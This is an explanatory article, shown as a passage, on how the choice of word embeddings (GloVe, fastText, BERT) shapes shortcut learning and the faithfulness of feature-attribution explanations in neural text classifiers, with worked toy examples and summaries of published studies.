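# How the choice of word embeddings changes the explanations of a neural text classifier

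## Text classifiers, word embeddings and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" to an email or "positive" to a film review. A neural text classifier does this with a network trained on labelled examples. Networks compute with numbers, so the classifier first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector (list) of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers. A static embedding is a table that gives each word one vector whatever its context; GloVe, word2vec and fastText are the best known. A contextual model, of which BERT is the standard example, is a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and its vector for a word depends on the words around it.

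People who use a classifier often want a reason for its label, and researchers have devised many methods for extracting one. Two classifiers with different embeddings can give a review the same label but yield different explanations. The embeddings, the layers above them and the explanation method can each cause the difference, so interpreting it requires some knowledge of all three.

### From a film review to a label

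A good classifier should label the review "The bank heist is never dull" positive. A tokenizer cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each unit with an integer. The integer only identifies a row in a table. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, points out that 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20.

GloVe normally assigns vectors to whole words, and a word missing from its table has no vector. BERT works on subword tokens. Its vocabulary of 30,000 entries includes word fragments, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into these. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, give the example of "tokeniser", which a subword tokenizer may split into "token", "ise" and "r". An explanation of a BERT classifier therefore scores fragments, and anyone comparing it with an explanation of a GloVe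 classifier must first decide how to merge those scores into one per word.

Each integer picks out one row of the table, so the review becomes six vectors, x₁ to x₆. They pass to the encoder, the layers between the word vectors and the output layer. The simplest encoder just averages them. If the output layer then applies a weight vector u and a constant b, the score for "positive" in a review of n words is

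f = b + (1/n)(u·x₁ + u·x₂ + … + u·xₙ).

In the averaging classifier, "dull" contributes the same amount to every review of the same length, and that amount can be read directly from the formula. Logistic regression on word counts, an older technique, has the same property because each word has a single coefficient. Even those coefficients need careful interpretation. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability in Practice* that when several words occur together and jointly predict a label, the model spreads the credit among them, so each looks unimportant. The additive formula that makes the averaging classifier transparent also limits it, since "never" can add its own amount to the sum but cannot reverse the effect of "dull".

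Richer encoders can take a word's context into account. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the vectors one at a time and updates a running state, so when it reaches "dull", the state already contains information from the earlier word "never". A bidirectional LSTM adds a second pass from right to left, and a GRU is a similar network with fewer parameters. A transformer layer processes all positions at once. It computes a new vector for each position as a weighted combination of vectors from the whole text, and these weights are called attention weights. The base version of BERT has twelve such layers.

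The output layer takes one vector for the whole text. An LSTM classifier may use the final state or an average of the states. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every text and uses the last layer's vector at that position. For a two-way label, the function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the output layer's score f into a probability.

### How GloVe and BERT acquire their vectors

GloVe vectors come from counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a matrix X whose entry Xᵢⱼ records how often word j occurs near word i in a large corpus. Their motivating observation concerns ratios. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable, while for "water" and "fashion", which do not separate the two words, the ratio was close to one. Ratios become differences once one takes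 logarithms, and differences are easy to express between vectors. The method accordingly fits the vectors by weighted least squares, minimising

J = Σ g(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ·w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

In this sum, wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector for word j, used when it is a neighbour, and the b terms are constants for each word. The weight g(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so rare pairs get little weight and pairs that never occur get none.

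The word "bank" has one row in X, which combines the words that appear near it in financial news with those that appear near it in descriptions of rivers. Under a generative model of text that Svozil takes from Arora and collaborators, the word's vector is approximately an average of hypothetical vectors for each sense, weighted by frequency. A GloVe classifier that reads the heist review therefore receives a vector that includes the river sense.

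Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to recover a random 15% of the tokens in each passage from the text on both sides. The missing word could be "bank" in both "the robbers emptied the ___" and "the canoe drifted towards the ___", but the network has to use different evidence to predict it in each case. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained the network to predict whether one passage really followed another. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. To make a classifier, one adds an output layer and usually continues training all the parameters on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

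Estimates of how far such a network moves a word away from a single fixed vector depend on the measure. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, collected the vectors of the same word in many sentences and found that the best single direction explained, on average, less than 5% of their variance, which suggests that little of the fixed vector survives. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared how neurons in nine transformers, including BERT, respond to one word in two senses and to two words with one sense. Across 407 ambiguous words, the shared word form produced more overlap than the shared meaning, although the gap narrowed in deeper layers, and faster in BERT than in models that read only from left to right. So the neurons still respond partly to the form "bank", even when the context makes its sense clear. Both studies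 examined pretrained networks, not classifiers fine-tuned on a task.

### What the two designs share

Unlike the averaging classifier above, an LSTM on GloVe vectors takes context into account, because its hidden state at "dull" also depends on the words before it. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) observes that pretrained word vectors affect only a model's first layer, and the rest must be trained from scratch. The LSTM therefore has to learn how "never" changes an adjective from labelled reviews alone, whereas BERT has already been trained on uses of the word in billions of words of other text.

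Howard and Ruder also showed how much pretraining matters, using an LSTM instead of a transformer. They pretrained it on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on film reviews. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it was also adapted to 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews. Pretraining the encoder is a separate decision from choosing a transformer, although BERT combines the two.

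BERT also begins with a lookup table. It first adds together vectors for the token, its position and the passage it belongs to, none of which depends on the neighbouring words. "Bank" in the heist review and "bank" in a fishing report therefore start from the same row of the table, and only the later layers distinguish the two meanings.

This detail matters for explanations because attribution methods usually score the vectors in the embedding table. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied such methods to the input embeddings of a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors and of BERT. A gradient score for "never" in BERT then measures how the output responds to a small change in a context-free vector, through every path in the twelve layers, including those that pass through "dull". At the last layer, each vector already contains information from other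 positions (token mixing), so a high score for "dull" there might reflect "never".

*ADE* (2026) proposes word representations built from a fixed vocabulary of inspectable vectors. It argues that in models like BERT, a word's embedding is inseparable from its sentence, which limits interpretability. This objection applies to the upper layers, but BERT's input embedding table can be inspected as easily as GloVe's. The difficulty is in following what the layers do with those embeddings.

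### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input token for its contribution to one prediction, and the scores can be displayed as a heatmap over the text. Some attribution methods differentiate the output with respect to the word vectors, while others delete or mask words and measure how the prediction changes. The model computes attention weights as it classifies, so displaying them requires no separate attribution step. Mohammadi and colleagues warn against reading these weights directly as explanations, because they can give a neutral word such as "the" more weight than a telling one such as "hate".

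A rationale is a subset of the text offered as the reason for the label. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, require it to be short enough to understand easily and sufficient for the model to make the same prediction. In the heist review, "never dull" might qualify. Some classifiers select a rationale first and classify from it alone, whereas most attribution methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied to a model that has already been trained.

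The remaining form of explanation describes what a hidden unit, or a combination of units, responds to across many texts. These descriptions can be badly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa inspected a feature extracted from the language model GPT-2 that had been automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".

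### Faithfulness, plausibility and the sources of disagreement

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose that heist films in the training data earned good reviews and that the classifier labels our review positive because of "heist". The word is then a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not expected to do so elsewhere. Highlighting "heist" would be faithful even though it would look like a mistake, whereas highlighting "never dull" would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise the model's true reasons would not need the explanation. They also recommend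 treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that explains two models differently when they make identical decisions must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one the field relies on, without debating its merits. It is too strong for comparisons between GloVe and BERT. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different procedures, and two classifiers that agree on a test set may disagree on other texts. A difference between the classifiers' explanations therefore has at least three possible sources.

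The models may use different cues. One relies on "heist", the other on "never dull", and a faithful method ought to report different words.

Two models may use the same cues but combine them differently. One might treat "never" as a mildly positive word and add it to the rest, while another might use it to reverse the sign of "dull". Both models depend on the same two words, but the correct explanation of each word's role differs between them.

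The explanation method may also behave differently on each model, even where the models work alike. For example, gradients shrink towards zero once a model's output has levelled off, so a cue that matters equally to two models can receive a small score in the more confident one. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, state in general terms that techniques developed for older models often fail to transfer directly to transformers. Methods can also disagree when the model is the same. In the study by Bastings and colleagues, which applied several methods to a single BERT model, one method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token in a film-review sentence, two others gave it the lowest and a fourth gave it a middling score.

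Telling these sources apart requires knowing the cue independently of the explanation, so Bastings and colleagues planted one. They added artificial examples to ordinary datasets, with invented tokens that determined the label, and then tested the trained models on texts where nothing else predicted it. Over nine such tests, the lowest accuracy was 99.8% for the LSTM and 99.7% for BERT, while models that had never seen the planted tokens in training scored 50%. Both architectures had evidently learned the same cue, which removes the first source of disagreement. With a single planted token, the models also have little to combine. When the label depended on which of two tokens came first, however, an LSTM and a transformer could still have worked out the order in different ways.

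### Why the embedding is hard to isolate

Researchers usually compare an LSTM on GloVe vectors with a fine-tuned BERT and attribute the difference to the embedding, even though the two models also differ in several other ways.

| | LSTM on GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Input units | normally whole words | words and fragments |
| Origin of the lookup table | co-occurrence counts | gap-filling, learned together with the encoder |
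| Encoder | recurrent layers | 12 or 24 transformer layers |
| Encoder before task training | random values | values from pretraining on about 3.3 billion words |

Changing the embeddings usually changes accuracy too. On unmodified sentences from film reviews, the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues trained reached 87.8% and BERT 93.1%, so some of the explanations compared must have been for different predicted labels. The name GloVe can also mislead, because the LSTM could adjust its GloVe vectors during training and may have ended with different ones.

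An experimenter can vary the embedding alone by keeping the same LSTM and replacing one static embedding table with another. Replacing GloVe with vectors from a frozen BERT also keeps the layers above the embedding the same, but each BERT vector is already the output of a twelve-layer encoder. Contextual embeddings always require an encoder to compute them, so no experiment can replace static embeddings with contextual ones without changing anything else.

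A static table made from a transformer comes closer to a useful control, because it carries some of what the transformer learned without its layers. Wada and colleagues describe several ways to make one. WordLlama reuses the input table of a large language model. Model2Vec passes each word through a transformer on its own, without a sentence, and stores the result. Their own method encodes 100 sentences that contain the word and averages the word's vectors. On one standard test of sentence similarity, their table scored 83.1, compared with 73.0 for fastText and 87.2 for the transformer it came from. On an ordinary processor, the table took 0.4 seconds and the transformer took 52.7.

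Static vectors remain in use mainly because they are fast, though *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) also cites work on interpretability as a reason. The paper describes retraining GloVe on newer text because the 2014 vectors lacked words such as "covid". The new vectors did about as well as the old ones on analogies and somewhat worse on word similarity, but a tagger using them was better at finding names in recent news. Models descended from BERT are also still being developed. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) released four new encoders for Polish, whose intended uses include classification.

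*StaRSE* (Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a static encoder for Russian that takes its starting values from the input table of a Russian BERT. On a Russian benchmark, the encoder scored 7.98 points above the best earlier static model and 2.60 points below a small transformer that takes about eighteen times as long per sentence. Larger transformers scored well above it. The encoder represents a sentence by the mean of its token vectors, scaled to unit length, so token order has no effect and "never" still cannot reverse the meaning of "dull".

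## How an embedding influences which words a classifier relies on

A training set usually contains more than one cue for each label. If the heist films in a set of film reviews were well received, "heist" predicts a positive label about as well as praise such as "never dull". A classifier can fit the data with either cue or a mixture of both, so the labels alone do not determine what it learns. The embedding also matters, because training tends to favour the cue that later layers can extract most easily from the word vectors. This ease is called the cue's extractability.

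### Two cues that always agree

A small invented example, which comes from no published study, shows the arithmetic. Let z₁ be +1 if a review mentions a heist and −1 if it does not. Let z₂ be +1 if the review praises the film and −1 if it does not. In the training set, z₁ and z₂ always equal each other and the label y. The embedding represents a review as the vector (a·z₁, b·z₂), where a and b are the strengths with which it carries the two cues. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs

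f = w₁·a·z₁ + w₂·b·z₂.

It outputs y on every training review whenever a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds one particular pair. Every training vector is either (a, b) or (−a, −b), so each update moves the weights along the direction (a, b), and they end at the shortest solution:

w₁ = a/(a² + b²), w₂ = b/(a² + b²).

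On a training review, the heist cue contributes a share a·w₁ = a²/(a² + b²) of the output, and praise contributes b²/(a² + b²). These shares are 0.9 and 0.1 if (a, b) = (3, 1), and 0.1 and 0.9 if (a, b) = (1, 3). Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly and would give the same outputs on a test set with the same pattern. On a review that mentions a heist but does not praise the film (z₁ = +1, z₂ = −1), the first outputs +0.8 and the second −0.8.

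A faithful attribution method should therefore attribute 90% of the prediction to "heist" in one classifier and 10% in the other, even when both label the review positive with the same score.

The exact split also depends on how the classifier is trained. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for both LSTMs and BERT, rescales each weight's updates separately. In this example it would keep w₁ and w₂ roughly equal, so strengths of 3 and 1 would give shares of about 0.75 and 0.25.

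If we add training reviews that mention a heist, contain no praise and carry a negative label, only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/b fits all the reviews. The length of the weight vector then has to grow from about 0.32 to 1 if b = 1, but only from 0.32 to 0.33 if b = 3. Training that favours small weights, for instance by penalising large ones, will therefore hinder this correction much more when the embedding encodes praise weakly.

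The example suggests that, with real embeddings, classifiers built on static vectors might rely more on single words than those built on BERT. BERT's upper layers may already encode a cue like "never dull", which an LSTM on GloVe vectors must learn to construct.

### Easy cues can displace reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled the difficulty of each cue in their experiments. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy cue from the first 16 positions. The hard cue, in the other 16, required computing an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), which a linear layer cannot do. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy cue's reliability between 50% and 100%. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then measured reliance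 on each cue using test data in which the other cue carried no information. The networks already relied more on the easy cue when it matched the label 80% of the time, though the hard cue was more reliable at 90%.

They also trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties determined the label equally well. After training, colour was much easier to recover from the hidden layers than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. Training sometimes made the less recoverable property harder to recover than before, even though that property still predicted the label perfectly.

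Neither experiment used text, but a text classifier built on pretrained vectors also doesn't start from random weights. By analogy, the pretrained vectors would determine which cues the classifier can read at the start of training.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of its input through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to report both correctly on new inputs, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. They then trained new classifiers on the vectors from that layer, using labels that the two properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied strongly on the easy property when both properties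 were highly predictive, but relied on the two about equally when both were only weakly predictive.

The two-cue example helps explain this pattern. If z₁ and z₂ vary independently across a collection of texts, the variance of a·z₁ is a², so a²/(a² + b²) is the fraction of the embedding's variance due to the heist cue. Lampinen and colleagues measured the same kind of fraction. Strong cues dominate when the cues nearly always agree, because the training data then provide little information about how to divide the credit between them. Weakly predictive cues often disagree, and those disagreements determine suitable weights.

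However, the properties a network learns most easily are not always the ones it represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues found that one type of image network represented shape most strongly although it learned colour first. In one set of experiments, training with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave hard properties a slight advantage. In transformers trained on English-like sentences, a noun's identity accounted for more variance near the output than whether it was plural, which they attribute to the larger number of possible answers. BERT's pretraining, in which the answer is one of 30,000 tokens, may favour word identity for the same reason, but they did not test that.

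### Measuring extractability in language

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tests whether extractability predicts which cue a fine-tuned language model will use. It measures extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has a list of sentences which of them contain the cue.

The procedure divides the list into blocks. The sender transmits the labels of the first, small block at one bit each. Both sides train the same classifier on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the first block has n₁ sentences and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on blocks 1 to i gives to the correct labels of block i + 1, the total is

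MDL = n₁ − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A classifier learns an easy cue from a few examples and then predicts the remaining labels accurately, so its total loss is small. Lovering and colleagues let all the network's parameters change during this measurement, so their result reflects how readily the whole network learns to detect a cue. This is broader than how well a new layer can detect the cue from fixed vectors.

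They began with an artificial task for an LSTM that learned its own embeddings. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which cost about 400 bits. The cue that truly defined the label varied:

| Cue that defines the label | MDL, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| the sequence contains 1 | 0.29 |
| the first two numbers are the same | 175.74 |
| two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 |
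| the first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 |

Sending the labels for 200,000 sequences without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. The two largest values exceed this because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted.

In the original training data, the shortcut and the true cue always occurred together. Lovering and colleagues then replaced some of the data with counterexamples that contained only the shortcut. When the true cue was the presence of the number 1, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to remove all errors. When the true cue was a match between the first and last numbers, the LSTM still made errors after counterexamples made up a large part of the training set.

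The English experiments used 20 tasks in which a model had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the true cue was agreement between verb and subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both the agreement and the shortcut. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the shortcut and is ungrammatical. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and counterexamples like the second sentence made up between 0% and 50% of the set. The models were BERT, three other pretrained transformers (T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM with GloVe embeddings.

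Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest proportion of counterexamples at which a model scored almost perfectly, and compared it with the ratio of the shortcut's MDL to the true cue's MDL. A higher ratio means that the true cue is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between this ratio and the proportion of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the true cue was easier to extract than the shortcut, the transformers used it even without counterexamples.

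Lovering and colleagues call the GloVe model's correlation of −0.58 weak, although GPT-2's was weaker, at −0.50. A better reason for caution is that the GloVe model learned the true cue in only 11 of the 20 tasks, even when they tested that cue on its own, while BERT learned it in all 20. The GloVe correlation also fell to 0.02 when they replaced MDL with a similar measure based on the learning curve, while BERT's remained at −0.64. The comparison also changes the encoder and its pretraining along with the embedding. The results support the link between extractability and use in several pretrained transformers, but they do not show that replacing GloVe with BERT vectors would by itself change which cue the classifier uses.

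Even for the transformers, the evidence is correlational. Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown that models use a feature because it is easy to extract. To test this, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, which might make grammatical cues easier to extract, and then checking whether the model later relies on different features.

Related experiments had similar results. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found that adding counterexamples helped less when the intended cue was harder to extract, and had no effect when that cue almost never appeared in training without the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models trained by reward instead of labelled examples also tended to rely on features that were easier to extract.

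### From representing grammar to relying on it

The amount of pretraining also affects which cue a classifier relies on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They pretrained 12 on between one million and one billion words each. The other came from RoBERTa's original developers, who had used about 30 billion words.

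In each of their 20 ambiguous tasks, Warstadt and colleagues paired a linguistic cue with a surface cue. For example, the training labels might match both whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains "the". After fine-tuning, they tested each model on sentences where the two cues disagreed and scored it from −1, for consistent use of the surface cue, to +1, for consistent use of the linguistic one.

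Most of the models could learn the linguistic cues when no surface cue competed with them, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four. But on the ambiguous tasks, all 12 models pretrained on less data relied mostly on the surface cues. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words favored the linguistic cues fairly regularly, and it still relied on surface cues much of the time.

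Small numbers of counterexamples had more effect on models with more pretraining. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to linguistic cues when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully did. Of the surface cues, most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but readily used capitalisation.

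Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the extra pretraining teaches a model which features matter, because it can represent them after much less of it. But linguistic cues may have kept getting easier to extract long after the models passed their control tasks. Those tasks showed that a model could learn a cue from plenty of unambiguous examples. They did not measure how quickly it learned. Some of the models with less pretraining data were also smaller, so the amount of text was not the only difference.

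These experiments included no static embeddings, and they do not show that contextual vectors make every grammatical property easier to use. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) compared fastText with a multilingual version of BERT using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a representation. It used Bayesian inference to measure how well a representation and a probe together suit a task, instead of looking only at the accuracy of the best trained probe. A representation scores well if many settings of the probe's weights predict the labels, and badly if only very particular weights do.

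fastText came out ahead for verb tense and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. BERT was ahead for grammatical case in the other languages and for dependency arcs, the links between a word and the word it depends on. A plausible explanation is that fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters. An English past tense often shows in the ending "-ed", and Turkish marks much of its grammar with suffixes. To link two words in a sentence, a model needs information about both, which a fixed vector for one of them cannot supply. The advantage of an embedding therefore depends on the cue.

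### Word associations that pass into a trained model

Embeddings also carry associations that have nothing to do with the task. If engineers appear mostly alongside men in the corpus, the vector for "engineer" may lie closer to "he" than to "she". Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, tested whether such associations affect the output of models that used GloVe, BERT and ELMo (an earlier contextual model made of LSTMs). The models performed natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

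Suppose a model is given the sentence "The engineer bought a bagel" and the proposed conclusion "The woman bought a bagel". The conclusion neither follows from the sentence nor contradicts it, because the sentence doesn't specify the engineer's gender. If the model answers "contradiction" here but "follows" when the conclusion mentions a man, it has treated an association between words as evidence. Dev generated such pairs from templates and scored models on how neutral their answers were. The tests covered gender and occupation for all three embeddings, and nationality and religion for GloVe and ELMo. She concludes that invalid associations in representations carry over to the tasks that use them.

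The embedding need not be the only source, since a model can also learn an association from its inference training data. Dev addressed this by changing the vectors themselves. If d is a vector of length one that points from "she" to "he", the replacement

v′ = v − (v·d)d

removes the part of v that lies along d. In the two-cue example, this amounts to setting the strength a to zero. Dev applied the change to GloVe's table, to ELMo's layers and to BERT's table of subword vectors, and repeated it with random directions as a control. If removing the gender direction makes answers more neutral and removing a random one does not, the information along the gender direction must have influenced the output. An experiment of this kind tests causation more directly than a correlation between extractability and use. In ELMo and BERT, however, later layers can also reconstruct gender from other words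 or other directions, so a change to one layer or to the input table need not remove it everywhere.

### Frozen and fine-tuned embeddings

A developer can freeze the embedding, so that training changes only the layers above it, or fine-tune it along with them. If the embedding is frozen, the strengths a and b stay as pretraining left them, and later layers can only weigh or combine what they receive. The choice of pretraining text alone can then affect the classifier. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) kept BERT's architecture, varied the pretraining corpus and trained simple classifiers on the resulting vectors with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. Pretraining on a small collection from the same domain as the task, such as 18 million words of film reviews, usually gave vectors about as useful as pretraining on 3.3 billion words of general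 text. The study measured how well the labels could be predicted, but did not examine which words the classifiers used.

Fine-tuning might seem to remove the problem, because it can strengthen a cue that pretraining left weak. In the two-cue example it does not. Let a and b change during training, starting from a₀ and b₀, while w₁ and w₂ again start from zero. For gradient descent with very small steps,

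a = a₀ cosh(s), w₁ = a₀ sinh(s),

where s grows as training proceeds. The same equations hold for b and w₂ with the same s, because the two cues always agree and so receive the same error signal. The heist cue contributes a·w₁ = ½a₀² sinh(2s) and praise contributes ½b₀² sinh(2s), so their shares remain a₀²/(a₀² + b₀²) and b₀²/(a₀² + b₀²). Starting strengths of 3 and 1 still lead to 0.9 and 0.1. Training can change the embedding, but nothing in the data favours the weaker cue until some examples separate it from the stronger one.

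Real networks are more complicated, but the result fits what Lovering and colleagues observed in transformers whose parameters were all trainable. They warn that fine-tuning may not uncover a needed feature if pretraining has not made it extractable enough.

The type of embedding also determines which words fine-tuning can affect. Fine-tuning a GloVe table changes only the vectors of words that occur in the training texts. If "heist" occurs there and "robbery" does not, the vector for "heist" can move away from the one for "robbery". If the table is frozen, the two vectors stay close, and a classifier that relies on "heist" will probably respond to "robbery" as well. Fine-tuning BERT changes layers that process every word, so it can alter how the classifier treats "robbery" even if that word never appears in the training texts.

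To study this question, researchers could train the same classifier twice on ambiguous data, once with the embedding frozen and once with it fine-tuned, and then test both versions on texts where the cues conflict. Neither Lovering and colleagues nor Warstadt and colleagues made that comparison.

### Readable cues and used cues

How easily a feature can be extracted from an embedding has so far been a fairly good guide to whether a classifier uses it, but *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the presence of easily readable features is a poor guide to how well a model performs. The models had to recognise whether the same team of researchers had written two scholarly passages. All the fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained encoder, ModernBERT, and used the same data and loss function,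 but they compared the passages in different ways. One model averaged the token vectors of each passage and compared the averages. Another matched each token vector in one passage with the most similar vector in the other and added up the similarities.

The token-matching model placed the right passage among its top 20 candidates 48.5% of the time, about four times as often as the averaging model (12.1%). Yet linear probes found the same stylistic features, including word length, punctuation and the frequency of common function words, in both models at almost every layer. For average word length, the best probe explained 57.5% of the variance in the averaging model, 58.0% in the token-matching model and 57.6% in E5, an encoder with no authorship training. Fine-tuning had evidently not created these features, and how well probes could detect them could not explain the gap in performance.

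Kulumba and colleagues also tried to find which layers determine each model's ranking. They ran the encoder on a passage by different authors, replaced its hidden vectors at one layer with those from the correct passage, and checked whether the model again ranked the correct passage higher. By their criterion, the replacement worked from layer 10 in the averaging model and from layer 16 in the token-matching model. These results are hard to interpret because the procedure, as they describe it, replaces all the vectors at a layer. The layers above should then compute exactly what they would for the correct passage, whichever layer they chose for the replacement.

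The probe results do not depend on that procedure, but the probes covered only stylistic features chosen in advance, and the models may have relied on others. Kulumba and colleagues varied the scoring method and kept the pretrained encoder the same, so they did not compare embeddings. Their findings also do not contradict those of Lovering and colleagues, who compared competing cues within one model at a time. The formula for the two-cue example assumes that the classifier applies a single linear layer to the vectors, and a different classifier can divide the credit differently for the same vectors.

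A probe can therefore show that a classifier has access to both "heist" and praise, but not which one determines the label. To find out which, an experimenter has to separate the cues, for example with heist reviews that contain no praise. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted serve the same purpose.

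## Where context enters the hidden computation

A list with one score per word completely describes a classifier that adds up a fixed value for each word. The list is incomplete if "never" changes what "dull" contributes. The encoder mostly determines which kind of classifier training produces, although the embedding determines the encoder's input.

### A bag of static vectors

In the averaging classifier, the score is the constant b plus a contribution cᵢ = (u·xᵢ)/n from each word, so these contributions explain the score completely. Replacing GloVe with fastText and retraining the classifier changes the values of the contributions but not the form of the explanation.

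The embedding table does restrict the values. For two words with vectors x and x′,

|u·x − u·x′| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖x − x′‖.

If the table is frozen and "dull" and "quiet" have almost the same vector, the classifier needs large weights to give them different credit.

Even in this simple model, a word's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it. Suppose that b is 0 and that u·x is 3 for "heist", 1 for "never", −1 for "dull" and 0 for the other words in "The bank heist is never dull". The score is then 3/6 = 0.5. The word "the" contributes nothing, but deleting it leaves five words and raises the score to 0.6. In general, deleting word i lowers the score by (u·xᵢ − m)/(n − 1), where m is the average of u·x over the review, so the effect depends on how the word compares with the average word. Replacing the word's vector with zeros, without shortening the review, lowers the score by exactly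 cᵢ.

### Recurrent networks as running totals

An LSTM can in principle combine words in far more complicated ways. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examines what trained networks do in practice, using LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler recurrent networks trained to label reviews as positive or negative.

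Let hₜ be the hidden state after t words, so that hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A fixed point is a state h* that the network leaves unchanged when the input is a vector of zeros, so h* = F(h*, 0). Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched numerically for states that nearly satisfy this equation and found about 500 for each architecture. In nearly all the networks, these states lay along a single curve, aligned with the direction the output layer uses to separate positive from negative.

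The hidden state's position along this curve is a running total. "Amazing" pushes the state towards one end and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. Every point on the curve is almost a fixed point, so the total persists until the next informative word. A state that moves off the curve returns to it within a few steps. This kind of curve is called a line attractor.

Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update:

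hₜ − h* ≈ A(hₜ₋₁ − h*) + Bxₜ.

B is the input Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the word vector. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in hidden unit i per unit change in the jth number of the vector. A, the recurrent Jacobian, contains the corresponding derivatives with respect to the previous state. If the network starts at h* and reads T words, repeated substitution gives

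h_T − h* ≈ Bx_T + ABx_{T−1} + A²Bx_{T−2} + …

Each word has its own term, which involves no other word. The powers of A determine how long a word's effect lasts. In the LSTM for Yelp reviews, the slowest-fading pattern of activity lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while an average review had about 175 words. The slowest pattern therefore hardly fades within a review, so a word has nearly the same effect on it wherever it occurs. If we keep only that pattern, each word adds v·x to the output score for some fixed vector v, as in the bag of vectors.

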